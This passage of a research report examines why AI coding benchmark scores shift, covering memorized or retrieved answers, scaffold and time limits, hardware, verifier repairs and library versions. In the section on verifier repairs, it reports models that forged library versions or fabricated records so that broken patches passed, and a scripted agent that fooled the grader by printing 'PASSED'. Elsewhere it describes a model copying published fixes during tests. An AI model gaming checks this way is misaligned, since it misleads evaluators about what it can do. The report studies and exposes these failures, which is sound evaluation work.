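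On Verified, most of the rejected patches that Aggarwal and Hu re-graded passed under looser tests, with no change to the instructions. This also suggests that much of the rise after repairs is legitimate. For SciCode and V2, outside experts could label each added sentence as a missing requirement or a hint, so that the gains on the two groups of tasks can be compared. Both teams have published their corrected tasks, so others could do this.

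## Leaked answers and benchmarks that refresh their tasks

A repair can make a benchmark easier by adding hints to the instructions, but a benchmark can also become easier without any edit if its answers reach the models. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public, so the reference patches were online before the benchmark existed. A model may have memorized a patch during training, which researchers call contamination. It may also retrieve the patch while working on the task.

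The number of points a leak adds depends on two shares:

points added = share of tasks with a leaked answer × share of those tasks the model would otherwise fail

The formula assumes that a model always passes a task once it has the answer. If a model knows the answers to 20% of the tasks but could solve three quarters of those tasks unaided, the leak raises its score by five percentage points. Studies of memorization mostly measure what share of the answers a model knows. It is harder to measure how many of those tasks the model could solve unaided, because researchers can't easily make a model forget an answer and try again.

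### What models remember of Verified

For its February 2026 post, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, reference patch and hidden tests. It had 15 turns per task to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model looked for new task-specific information in each answer and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could have given away the solution in its questions, so a second judge checked the "strong" cases for such leaks.

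All three models reproduced details of some tasks. When GPT-5 supplied only the ID of django-11099, the task about usernames that end in a line break, Gemini produced the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` and the exact line numbers of both changes. The user who reported the fault had proposed a pattern starting with `\A`, and only the merged fix starts with `^`, so Gemini must have learned the fix itself and not just the issue. It reproduced the issue less exactly, rewording the title and replacing the user's proposed pattern with the merged one.

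Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library. It also reproduced a code comment word for word, along with the four lines below it that the fix removed. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from another Django issue and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added.

OpenAI published these as examples and did not report how many tasks each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures. The researchers showed models the issues from Verified a piece at a time, without access to the code, and human experts checked each answer for details that had not yet appeared. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks produced what the researchers call clear evidence of leakage. This includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have inferred from the issue.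 For more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests.

### Knowing the project or knowing the fix

A programmer who has worked on Django for years knows where its username checks are without having seen any particular fix. Models may have similar knowledge of popular projects, and it helps them on real work as well as on benchmarks. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tried to separate this general familiarity from memory of specific tasks.

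In the first test, the researchers gave ten models only an issue and the project's name, and asked them to name a file that the reference patch changed. In the second, they deleted the functions that the patch had changed and asked models to rewrite them, given the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured how many five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the real one.

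| Source of tasks | Correct file, OpenAI's o3 | Matching sequences, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 34.9% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 13.9% |

Some issues mention the right file by name. Even without those issues, o3 still did better on Verified, where it named the right file for 70% of issues, than on other projects, where it did so for 47%.

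Part of the difference between Verified and the other sets comes from OpenAI's screening in 2024, which kept tasks with clearly described issues. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because neither set went through that screening. All ten models were better at naming files for the older tasks, by 9 to 19 points. Both sets come from the same projects, so general familiarity with those projects does not fully explain the gap. But models may know a project's older layout better than its recently added or moved files, so the gap does not prove that they remembered the fixes.

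A third test checked more directly whether models had memorized the fix. The models saw only the code before each changed passage and had to continue it. Liang and colleagues counted a task as compromised if a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, especially where the change is short and the preceding code makes it predictable. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, so they could not use newer tasks to estimate how often guesses succeed.

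The share rose across Anthropic's models, from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. If the remembered passages helped the models pass, some of the rise in their published scores came from memory. The three GPT models in the test showed no such increase, with shares between 17.4% and 18.4%.

### How much memory adds to a score

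A model that can recite a task's patch may also be able to solve the task without remembering it. The issue for django-11099, for example, nearly spells out the fix. Most recent models would probably solve that task without having seen the patch, so remembering it adds little or nothing to their scores.

Memory matters more when the tests require something that the issue leaves out. For example, in django-14725, one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes mention the parameter, so the model could have learned about it without seeing the patch or the benchmark.

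OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only this task. If memory, rather than good guesses or misjudged tasks, explains all 31 passes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score.

To estimate the effect on overall scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in Verified. They reworded the issues and renamed files, classes and functions, so Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. They also changed the order of definitions within files and rewrote code near the fault in a different style. The disguised code still had the original fault and otherwise behaved as before. They then ran four models in mini-SWE-agent on the original and disguised versions.

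| Model | Original | Disguised | Points lost | Points lost from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | not tested |

Gemini's 14.4-point loss is on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. If the disguise had no effect on the other 200, the loss on all of Verified would be 8.6 points.

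These losses reflect both the agents' memory of the fixes and their familiarity with the project. When Chen and colleagues changed only the wording of the issues, the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini stayed the same and DeepSeek's fell by two points. Renaming lowered scores far more, and over 80% of the agents' additional actions in the disguised projects were spent navigating the code. On django-11999, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. A human expert on Django would also work more slowly if someone had renamed everything.

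The new names may also be less helpful even to a model that has never seen the original code. `QuerySet` suggests a set of database queries, while its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting. To check whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

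This supports their view that the disguise mainly removes familiarity, but it is a weak check. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified. A quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a loss that small. The disguise may also fail to suppress some memories, since a model might recognize a task from the reworded issue. The losses of 6 to 11 points on the full benchmark are therefore only a rough guide to how much memory and familiarity raised these models' scores.

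### Answers that models find during the test

Retrieval is easier to measure than memorization, because evaluators can block access to the answers and run the same model again. Dan and colleagues did this with a model they had found copying fixes in SWE-Bench Pro. Of the 351 tasks it had passed by copying, it passed only 237 without access. The 114 lost passes lowered its score on the 731-task benchmark by 15.6 percentage points.

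In terms of the formula, the model had copied answers for 48% of the benchmark's tasks and failed 32.5% of those without the answers, so the estimated effect of copying is 48% × 32.5%, or 15.6 points. It could solve about two thirds of the copied tasks on its own. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because a model that repeats tasks fails some by chance, and the calculation leaves out any tasks that it failed at first and solved later.

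A stronger model may gain almost nothing from network access. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2. With the network closed, it failed four of the 642 tasks, so opening the network could have raised that score by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Some SWE-bench test environments also exposed the answers, because they included project history from after the fix. The same fault later appeared in Pro. The effect on scores varies greatly between models. Cursor, which tested its own model Composer 2.5 alongside others, found that a stricter setup on Pro lowered scores by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 Max and 20.7 for Composer 2.5. The stricter setup would therefore take more than 13 points off any apparent gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 Max.

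Blocking access to leaked fixes lowers scores and can make a better model look worse than its predecessor. Suppose a company's old model scored 80%, with 15 of those points coming from copied fixes. The company then tests its new model without access to the fixes and reports 70%, a drop of 10 points. Re-running the old model under the same conditions would give 65%, so the new model is 5 points better.

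According to Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page, Epoch blocks network access and removes all project history from after the date of the issue. SWE-Bench Pro V2 also removes the fixes from the project history and blocks network access while the agent works. These steps don't stop a model from remembering a patch it saw in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in V2, where the fixes are older than the models they tested.

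### LiveCodeBench

Benchmark makers can try to keep their tasks out of training data. OpenAI recommends protecting published tasks with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find and remove benchmark files. These measures work only if developers filter their data carefully, and they cannot help with fixes that are already public. Benchmark makers can also test a model on problems written after its training data ends.

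*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with problems from programming contests. Contest sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder regularly publish new problems, and the benchmark records the date of each. The 2024 version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. An evaluator counts only the problems published after a model's cutoff date, which is when its training data ends. If the developer has not published a cutoff date, the evaluator uses the model's release date instead.

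The dates also reveal contamination, because a contaminated model's score should fall once the problems are newer than its training data. A 33-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems published after its November 2023 training cutoff. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

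A falling score could also mean that the problems became harder. An evaluator can check this by seeing whether other models' scores fell at the same time. GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before any of the problems appeared, and Jain and colleagues found no drastic change in its score from month to month. A sudden increase in difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's drop. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, which suggests that its training data included LeetCode problems but few from AtCoder.

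The same comparison gives an estimate of the leak's effect:

effect of the leak ≈ fall in the suspect model's score − fall in the score of a model that had seen neither set

Small drops are hard to interpret. The benchmark has 235 LeetCode problems from 13 months, or about 18 a month, so a score of 50% in a single month has a 95% margin of error of about 23 points. DeepSeek's fall is much too large to be chance, but Codestral's 8-point drop is less certain, even though it was measured over longer periods.

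When Jain and colleagues compared the models on LiveCodeBench, they left out all problems from before September 2023 because DeepSeek's models had probably been trained on some of them. That left 349 of the 511 problems. The benchmark's makers have since added later problems in numbered releases, so a LiveCodeBench score has to be reported with both a release number and a range of dates.

### SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live

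*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to repairs in real software. Its system continuously collects new tasks from GitHub and checks them, using much the same method as SWE-bench. A language model then rates how clear the issue is, how hard the task is and whether the tests are fair. The first benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. The team runs every model itself, five times, in the same plain scaffold, and marks any score that includes tasks older than the model's release.

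The team looked for contamination by comparing scores on tasks from January 2025 with scores on tasks from March and April. GPT-4.1's score fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, while the other twelve entries gained 0.9 points on average. This is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 had seen the January tasks. The published percentages imply that the two sets had only 117 and 105 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could produce such a difference. In addition, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April, after many of the March and April tasks had appeared.

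All seven models the team compared scored higher on Verified than on the new tasks. A version of DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 scored 39.7% on Verified and 21.3% on the March and April tasks. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because people screened the tasks in Verified, while SWE-rebench relies on automatic checks. Its makers expect some unclear or unsolvable tasks to remain and lower its scores.

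Comparing two versions of the same model avoids part of this problem. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the version from December 2024 by 4.5 points on Verified. On the new tasks, it led by 2.6 points in the January set and trailed by 0.6 in the set from March and April. One would expect its lead to shrink like this if it had seen more of Verified than the older version had, but differences of two or three points on about 100 tasks could also be due to chance.

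SWE-bench-Live, a separate project, also continuously collects new issues to limit contamination. Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks are too small and cover too few types of issues to represent the range of real software work.

New tasks guard against models recalling answers from training, but agents can still look up the fix, which is often online by the time of the test. SWE-rebench (2026) therefore turns off web search when it runs the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no such setting, so SWE-rebench checked by hand that Junie had not relied on web searches beyond the task's original repository.

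### Why scores from different months are hard to compare

The difficulty changes with each new set of tasks. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on SWE-rebench and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8%. On the February tasks, the same models scored 58.5% and 57.4%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 57.6% on the December tasks to 52.5% on the February tasks.

The team also changed its method in February, so harder or easier tasks are only one possible cause of the change in scores. It removed the 80-step limit and took the worked examples out of the prompt. For some tasks, it began telling models the names of functions that the tests call, which removes a common reason for rejecting correct solutions. The published scores do not show how much of Kimi K2.5's 20.6-point rise came from the tasks and how much from the method.

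Such changes can easily look like progress. Qwen3.5-397B scored 59.9% in February, 22 points above Kimi K2.5's January score, but the two models' scores on the February tasks differed by only 1.4 points.

Evaluators can avoid this error by running older models again on the new tasks. Running new models on the old tasks does not work, because their training data may include the answers. Tasks that are safe for today's models also become unsafe for later ones, so evaluators have to keep re-running older models for as long as they want to extend the trend.

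Testing models on each new set of tasks is expensive, and SWE-rebench does it only for some. In April 2026, its leaderboard had scores on the February tasks for 34 of 97 entries and listed the other 63, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, as "N/A". No single set of tasks therefore covers the whole period, and measuring a longer trend requires linking neighboring sets through the models tested on both.

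Small task sets add further uncertainty. The February set had 57 tasks, each worth 1.8 points. At a pass rate of 60%, the choice of tasks creates a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The leaderboard lists errors of 0.5 to 2.8 points, but these cover only the variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, and the next nine entries were within 5.3 points of it.

SWE-rebench has since moved to larger updates. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an update covering March, April and part of May added 110 tasks. That reduces the margin of error for a 60% score to about 9 points, but users have to wait longer for new tasks. According to Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026), the collection had grown to 860 Python tasks, sorted by month, by June 2026. Users can combine several months to get more precise scores, but fewer models will have run on all the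 tasks and predate every one of them.

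## Changes to scaffolds, grading code and computing environment

SWE-rebench removed its 80-step limit and rewrote its prompt in February 2026, which could have raised scores even on identical tasks. A new scaffold, a corrected verifier or a computer with more memory can also raise scores. These changes don't appear in the task list, and the benchmark usually keeps its name.

### Epoch AI's new scaffold

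Epoch AI made a large change of this kind on February 12, 2026, when it upgraded the scaffold, software environments and token limits in version 2.0.0 of its SWE-bench Verified test, according to the test's change log. The model now takes an action, sees the result and a reminder of its remaining token budget, and then takes the next action. It can run commands and has two editing tools, one in Anthropic's format and one in OpenAI's. The limits are 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens that the model's provider has stored from earlier turns. Epoch has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

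Epoch re-ran key models and reports that their performance improved "significantly". The log does not include the old and new scores or the separate effect of each of the three upgrades. Epoch's default chart now starts at version 2.0.0, so the upgrade does not look like a sudden improvement in the models. Models that Epoch did not re-run are missing from that chart, which shortens the history it covers.

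Other comparisons suggest how large the effect of a scaffold can be. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's models on SWE-Bench Pro in two scaffolds. One was OpenAI's own Codex, and the other was Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these results next to OpenAI's published scores:

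| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. OpenAI reported a score of 57.7% for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both models in Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. The scaffold may not explain the whole change, because CAIS also hid each project's history and blocked access to GitHub. Even when CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, the model scored three points lower than OpenAI had reported.

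### Three models in three scaffolds

Dan and colleagues found mostly smaller differences on SWE-Bench Pro V2. They ran three models in three general-purpose scaffolds on all 642 tasks. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool for running commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have the 30-second limit.

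| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The spreads are calculated from unrounded scores. Inkling solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Dan and colleagues also calculated that the task explains 32% of the variation between passing and failing runs, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Almost all the rest is variation from run to run on the same task.

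A share of 0.3% sounds negligible, but it describes the outcomes of single runs, which depend mostly on the task and on chance. If two scaffolds have an average pass rate of *p* and their scores differ by *d*, the scaffold's share of the variance is

(*d*/2)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

By this calculation, a scaffold that changes the total score by 11 points explains only 1.3% of the variance when the average pass rate is 65%. In the V2 study, OpenCode's average over the three models was 3 points higher than Pi's. Even the choice of model explains only 2.7% of the variance, although Kimi K3 scored 8.5 points higher than Inkling on average.

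The most obvious remaining explanation for the small spreads for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is that both models were close to the maximum score. They failed only 15 to 28 tasks in each scaffold, so no scaffold could have added 11 points. Inkling had more room to improve, and its score varied more. CAIS's comparison also included Codex, which OpenAI builds for its own models, while Dan and colleagues tested only general-purpose scaffolds.

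The time rules may have narrowed the spreads too. Each attempt had 50 minutes, and the researchers repeated any attempt that ran out of time without passing, which reduces the penalty for a slow scaffold. Scaffolds also differed in token use, even where scores were close. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in Pi. A tight token limit could have lowered its score in mini-SWE-agent.

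### Time limits

The clearest evidence on time limits comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling a program. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, whose writers set limits on time, memory and processors based on what they had needed themselves.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran version 2.1, their repaired version of the benchmark, with time limits up to 32 times the original. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but most of this gap disappeared with the longer limits. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The models could solve most of the same tasks in either scaffold but needed more time in Terminus-2.

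Time limits help explain why some scaffold effects are large and others small. A slow scaffold makes a model fail many more tasks when time is short, but only a few more when time is plentiful. Time was often short on Terminal-Bench, where more than half of all failed runs ended at the time limit. In Claude Code, the share was 68%. About 12% of the timed-out runs that the verifier graded still passed.

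A time limit also makes the score depend on how fast the model's servers respond. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the servers, though Anthropic did not measure this. A developer with faster servers could get a higher score for the same model.

The Terminal-Bench team now allows eight hours for each task in version 4.0, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. The score therefore better reflects what a model can eventually do, but it is less useful to people who need quick results.

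### Memory and processors

Anthropic studied how computing resources affect scores after its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its runs crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own software. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the task's memory allowance, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

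Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest setting made the recommended memory and processor allowances hard limits, and 5.8% of runs crashed. When containers could use up to three times the allowance, crashes fell to 2.1%. The score rose by less than two points, which could be due to chance. Most of the crashed runs were not on their way to a correct solution anyway.

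With no limit, crashes fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points. Fewer crashes cannot explain all of that gain, so the extra resources must also have helped the model solve tasks. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing many Python libraries. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. From the strictest setting to no limit, the score rose by six points.

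The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the tasks ten times each and found that raising memory to five times the usual amount increased the score by 1.54 points. The company advises being skeptical of leads of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

These experiments do not separate the effects of memory and processors on Terminal-Bench, and more processors are not always better. In a task called caffe-cifar-10, the software built more parts in parallel when it detected more processors, and ran out of memory. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai fixed this by limiting the number of visible processors. It also installed system tools that Claude Code needed to run without crashing. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai's environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, a gain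 of about five tasks.

The way an evaluator connects to a model can also affect the model's score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface. Epoch also found that some companies that host open models return empty or cut-off answers, which count as failures by the model.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

When METR updated its time-horizon estimates to version 1.1, it moved its tests from Vivaria, software it developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to complete it, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR also revised its task suite in the update, so to measure the effect of the new software alone, it compared five models on the old tasks in both systems.

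| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Paired tests, which compared each model's results task by task, found statistically significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. METR suggests that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizons changed by similar percentages, but the paired difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant.

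METR also ran three of the models in both systems on its revised tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. Since o3 did no worse in Inspect on these tasks, its earlier disadvantage there probably came from chance or from a few of the old tasks.

A change that barely affects the newest model can still steepen a trend. On the old tasks, the time horizon grew 31-fold from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 in Vivaria and 45-fold in Inspect. Growth was higher in Inspect entirely because GPT-4o's estimate was lower there, as Opus 4.5's estimate was also slightly lower, which on its own would have reduced the growth. The difference is about half a doubling, compared with five doublings in total, and some of it could be chance.

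### Repairs to the verifier

Scores can also change after a model has finished its work. In the SWE-Bench Pro task mentioned earlier, where edits to a data file conflict, the model has to change how the software tool flipt handles its tracing settings. A correct patch also updates a sample configuration file, `advanced.yml`, but the hidden tests come with their own edits to that file, written for the original version.

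The old verifier restored the test code before adding the hidden tests, but it did not restore the sample file, which the model had changed. The hidden tests' edits to that file no longer matched its contents, so the verifier recorded a failure without testing the solution. In total, 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because of such conflicts. The new verifier first restores every file that the hidden tests edit, and none of the two models' runs now fail for this reason.

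If each model had run once on all 731 tasks, the 44 runs would account for an average of three percentage points per model. Dan and colleagues do not give the total number of runs, so the effect could have been smaller.

They made several other repairs to the grading software. For example, one testing program had started up to 128 parallel processes on small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran", so they limited it to four processes on 239 tasks.

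Another repair, to the verifier, lowers scores. The old verifier ran in the same container where the agent had worked, so changes outside the patch could affect it. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a scripted agent. The agent fixed nothing and replaced the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED", and the verifier gave it full credit.

Some models exploited the same weakness. In three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash could not download a library and instead fabricated records or altered stored library files. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling also forged a library version. These solutions passed in the agent's own container but failed when the new verifier applied their patches in a fresh container.

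### Library versions

Solutions to SciCode's problems depend on numerical libraries. Hu and colleagues graded each answer in two software environments, one with library versions from 2024 and one with versions from 2025, and accepted it if it passed in either. For each of the four models they analyzed, 7 to 9 of the answers to the 287 subproblems passed only in the newer environment. Grading in the older environment alone would have lowered the models' scores by 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

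Of the 32 affected answers across the four models, 25 failed because of a missing library, not an old version. The 2024 environment lacked matplotlib, which draws charts. Problem 80 loads matplotlib at the start, so every answer to it failed regardless of the model's code. Another six answers failed because of a version conflict in problem 65, where one library produced numbers in a high-precision format that an older version of another library rejected. Hu and colleagues did not find the cause of the last failure.

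The four models lost nearly the same subproblems, so their ranking on subproblems hardly changed. The effect on main problems was less even because scoring on these is all-or-nothing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved two more main problems in the newer environment, GLM-5.2 solved one more, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved no more than before.

Library updates can also make stored answers obsolete. When Hu and colleagues ran SciCode's unchanged reference code with current libraries, it produced different answers for five subproblems. On four of these, all four models failed with the old answers and passed with the new ones.

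A benchmark can therefore change even if its maintainers never edit it. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 12 had problems because packages, websites or other outside resources had changed since release. Such changes can also raise scores. In a task called overfull-hbox, a broken installation left the verifier with nothing to check answers against, so it accepted wrong answers. The average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

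### What a score must state to be repeatable

Anyone who wants to repeat a score needs to know the dataset version, the scaffold and its version, the model's effort setting, the budget, any exclusions and the number of runs. Dan and colleagues provide all of these for Kimi K3's 97.7% in OpenCode:

| Item | What they report |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | SWE-Bench Pro V2, all 642 tasks |
| Scaffold and version | OpenCode 1.18.29 |
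| Effort setting | Maximum |
| Budget | 50 minutes per task, with no limit on turns or thinking tokens |
| Exclusions | No tasks; one repeat for attempts that timed out or crashed without passing |
| Number of runs | One counted attempt per task |

The budget should also include the hardware. CAIS, for example, states that each task had 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 100 minutes. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same system can differ by several points, so the number of runs matters. Evaluators should explain how they count crashed runs, since dropping them gives a higher score than counting them as failures.

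Model announcements usually put such details in a note, and the amount of detail varies. In its note for GPT-5, OpenAI listed the 23 tasks it had left out. Anthropic described its Terminal-Bench runs more fully when it announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Buchanan and colleagues, it reported using the Terminus-2 scaffold for all models except OpenAI's, which ran in Codex. It also reported that containers could use up to three times their guaranteed resources and that each task was run 5 to 15 times.

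Even a detailed note covers only one set of runs. To compare the resulting score with last year's, a reader has to find last year's note and work out what changed. Epoch saves readers much of this work by keeping a change log, where it dates and numbers each update and states whether it expects existing scores to be affected. For example, version 2.0.2 corrected how Epoch counted the reasoning tokens of Google's models, and Epoch did not expect this to change any existing score. The log would be more useful if it included the scores from before and after version 2.0.0. Epoch's description of its method also leaves out the number of runs per model.

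The Terminal-Bench team encodes similar information in its version numbers. A change in the first number means evaluators must run the models again, for example because the tasks or time limits have changed. A change in the second means they can regrade saved results with the new verifier. A change in the third means old scores remain valid. The move from version 3.0 to 4.0 changed both tasks and resource limits, so it required new runs.

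Changes to the computing environment include fixing a library at one version when earlier runs used different versions. In those earlier runs, an update could have broken a task after some models were tested but before others were, creating a hidden difference between their scores.

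## Replacing a benchmark and linking the old scale to the new

Most of the changes described so far keep most of a benchmark's tasks. When models solve nearly all of those tasks, someone usually builds a harder benchmark, and scores start low again. Scale AI did this in September 2025, when leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The best of them scored about 23% on its new benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but eight months later the record on Pro was 80.3%.

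### How Scale AI designed Pro

Scale AI wanted longer tasks that models were less likely to have seen in training. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changes to only one or two lines. For Pro, Scale AI excluded tasks whose reference patches change fewer than ten lines. The average patch in Pro changes 107 lines in four files.

The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and form three sets:

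| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Only Scale AI, which can use them to check for overfitting to the public set |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Only Scale AI, which obtained the code from startups and publishes the scores |

The public and held-out sets use code under "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage companies from training models on the code.

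OpenAI dropped tasks with vague descriptions when it made Verified, whereas Scale AI had people rewrite such descriptions for Pro. They added a list of requirements and, where the tests call particular functions, the names of those functions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 22.7% and 8.2%. GPT-5's initial score on Pro could therefore have been about 8% or 26% with the same codebases and tests, depending on how much detail the instructions included.

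### Rival scores on the same tasks

GPT-5 led Scale AI's first leaderboard with 23.3%. In those runs, a model had to stop after 50 turns (a turn is one action and its result) or once it had cost two dollars. Scale AI later ran some models on the same 731 tasks with up to 250 turns and no cost limit.

| Model | 50 turns and $2 | 250 turns, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 41.8% |
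| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |

The looser limits more than doubled Sonnet 4's score. If Scale AI had used them from the start, the fall from Verified would have been to about 43%, not 23%. The scores with the looser limits also changed at first. An early results page, which Scale AI marked as subject to change, listed GPT-5 at 36.3% with those limits.

The limits also exaggerate how much scores rose afterward. Anthropic itself reported the record score, 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. That record is 57 points above GPT-5's first score but only 38 points above Sonnet 4's score with 250 turns, and Sonnet 4 was already available when Pro came out.

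In October 2026, the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was only 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, mainly because Scale AI runs the models itself and had not listed Fable 5 or any other Claude model newer than Opus 4.6. The leaderboard also combines results from different setups. The top five entries ran in mini-SWE-agent, while others ran in the older SWE-agent with 250 turns, and some still have the 50-turn limit. GPT-5.2 scored 29.9%, 12 points below the older GPT-5, even though it scored higher on Verified. This is more likely because the limits differed than because GPT-5.2 is a worse model.

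Three models have scores from Scale AI, from their developers and from CAIS, which ran them in the Terminus-2 scaffold:

| Model | Scale AI | CAIS | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
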